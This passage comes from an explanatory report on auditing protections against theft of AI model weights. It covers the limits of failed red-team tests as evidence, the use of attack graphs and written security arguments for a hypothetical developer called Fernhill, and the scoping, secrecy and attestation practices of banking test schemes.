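Even after ten failed attempts, the results alone can't rule out that the next attacker has a one in four chance of succeeding. A company that tests once every three years would need 27 years to collect those ten results.

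The true rate may be far below the bound, and a company may have other good reasons to think it is. But one failed red-team attempt is, by itself, compatible with almost any level of security.

### Why ten tests may count as one

The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but in real tests they rarely are. A team that returns with the same people and tools will probably miss the same path again. Suppose 30 percent of the teams Fernhill might hire would always find a way to the weights and the others never would. If Fernhill hires ten teams at random, all ten fail about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰). If it picks one team at random and hires it ten times, all ten attempts fail 70 percent of the time.

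The SILENTSHIELD exercise suggests that this happens in practice. The agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways, and a new team with different methods got past nearly all their detection.

Automated attempts have the same problem on a larger scale. If a script tries to get data out once a day for a year and always fails, that puts an upper bound of 0.8 percent on the success rate, but only for the methods in the script. AI agents are more flexible and have made repeated attempts much cheaper, as the $168 runs on Zero Energy showed. But copies of one model may well overlook the same things, so a company would learn more by using models from several developers.

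The attempts must also be comparable to the attack the company fears. The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the legal and ethical limits that testers must respect. Testers can't bribe an engineer or threaten someone's family, for example. The Bank therefore asks testers to say what else they could have achieved with more time and resources.

The difference in effort is also large. Six testers working for 14 weeks put in about 1.6 person-years. RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 people for a year, roughly 60 times as much, and an OC5 attacker has 1,000 people for several years. Giving the testers access to designs and credentials narrows the gap, but nobody knows by how much. A well-funded test can come reasonably close to matching a criminal syndicate of ten professionals, so the testers' failure to break in is more informative about SL3 than about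 SL4 or SL5.

### Combining a graph, tests and a written argument

Since failed attempts prove so little by themselves, an auditor also needs reasons to believe that the paths are closed. The tests can then check those reasons. For Fernhill, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim precisely, for example that a criminal syndicate can't get 100 GB of the weights out within a year, and list every copy of the weights.
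2. Build an attack graph from permissions, credentials and network rules. Search it forward from likely footholds and backward from each copy, and ask the staff who run the systems to correct it.
3. For every path, name a layer that cuts it and explain why the layer would stop an attacker who has everything gained earlier on the path.
4. Test the links that many paths share and the layers with the weakest evidence.
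5. Pay people who didn't write the argument to look for a path it leaves out.

Suppose Fernhill has made the repairs suggested earlier. Weight storage now accepts the service credential only from the test machine, and the firewall allows uploads only to the company's own cloud account. Fernhill has also limited how much data can leave the protected area that contains weight storage and the test machine. The argument might then look like this:

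| Path | Layer that cuts it | Test | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a phished researcher to weight storage | Storage rejects the credential from other machines | Testers with a researcher's session and the credential try to open storage | Researchers get access to the test machine |
| From the supplier's login to an outside account | Firewall rejects other cloud accounts | Testers on the test machine try to upload a large dummy file | Fernhill approves a new outside service |
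| Any network path missing from the graph | Limit on data leaving the protected area | Automated and manual attempts from inside the area | Someone stores a copy of the weights elsewhere |

The table also shows that only the firewall and the data limit protect the weights on the supplier's path. If one group of administrators can change both, the two layers aren't independent.

The data limit in the last row protects only the copies behind it, so the argument also depends on the list of copies. That list needs its own test, such as searching the company's machines for very large files.

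A failed attempt is more useful as evidence when the auditor knows why it failed. If the testers' upload stopped because the firewall rejects every account except Fernhill's, other people can inspect that rule and judge whether it would stop a stronger attacker. If the testers ran out of time, as CISA's team did near the industrial equipment, the result is little evidence that an attacker with another year would fail. The auditor should record the reason for each failure separately from the number of failures.

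This procedure can still go wrong. A confident writer can name a layer for every path even if some of the layers are weak, and reviewers may get used to approving the document. The people looking for omissions should therefore not report to the team that wrote the argument. Fernhill also has to repeat the relevant tests whenever a change listed in the table's last column occurs, which may be long before the next yearly audit.

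### Scope and secrecy

Testers can find paths only through systems they have permission to touch. If Fernhill gave them the same scope as its SOC 2 auditor, they would never open the research group's files. Fernhill would do better to define the scope by the target, which is every copy of the weights, and to record each exclusion in the argument as an untested assumption.

Some exclusions are unavoidable. Fernhill can't authorize anyone to attack its supplier's laptops without the supplier's consent. But it can give the testers the supplier's maintenance login and let them start from there. The test then covers everything on the path except the theft of the login.

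A company may also limit the scope to get a better result. In CBEST, testers are responsible for telling the regulator if a bank excludes vulnerable systems, warns its defenders or presses for a favorable report. A TIBER-EU test manager, who works for the authorities, can refuse to recognize a test if anyone cheats. An AI developer that hires its own red team has no such outside oversight unless it agrees to it.

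Tests can also do damage. Both banking schemes test live systems, and the bank's control group can halt a CBEST test if it threatens an important service. At an AI developer, a successful test with real weights would create another copy to protect, so the testers should use a worthless file of the same size and format.

A thief could use the full report of a successful test to repeat the attack. CBEST participants use a code name for the bank and remove system names and other technical details from the reports they send to the regulator. At SL4, RAND recommends that companies treat important details of how they protect model weights as sensitive and restrict where staff may discuss them.

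If a developer publishes only that "an expert team tested our security", outsiders learn almost nothing. The developer could safely add which attackers the team simulated, which copies of the weights were in scope, where the testers started, what help they got and how long they worked. After closing the paths used in successful attempts, it could also state how many attempts reached the target.

An independent body could read the rest. At the end of a TIBER-EU test, the lead test manager signs an attestation that the test followed the rules, and authorities in other countries can rely on it without repeating the test. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure. A similar attestation for tests of the security around model weights would let a government or a customer trust a developer's account of its test without seeing the routes the testers found.
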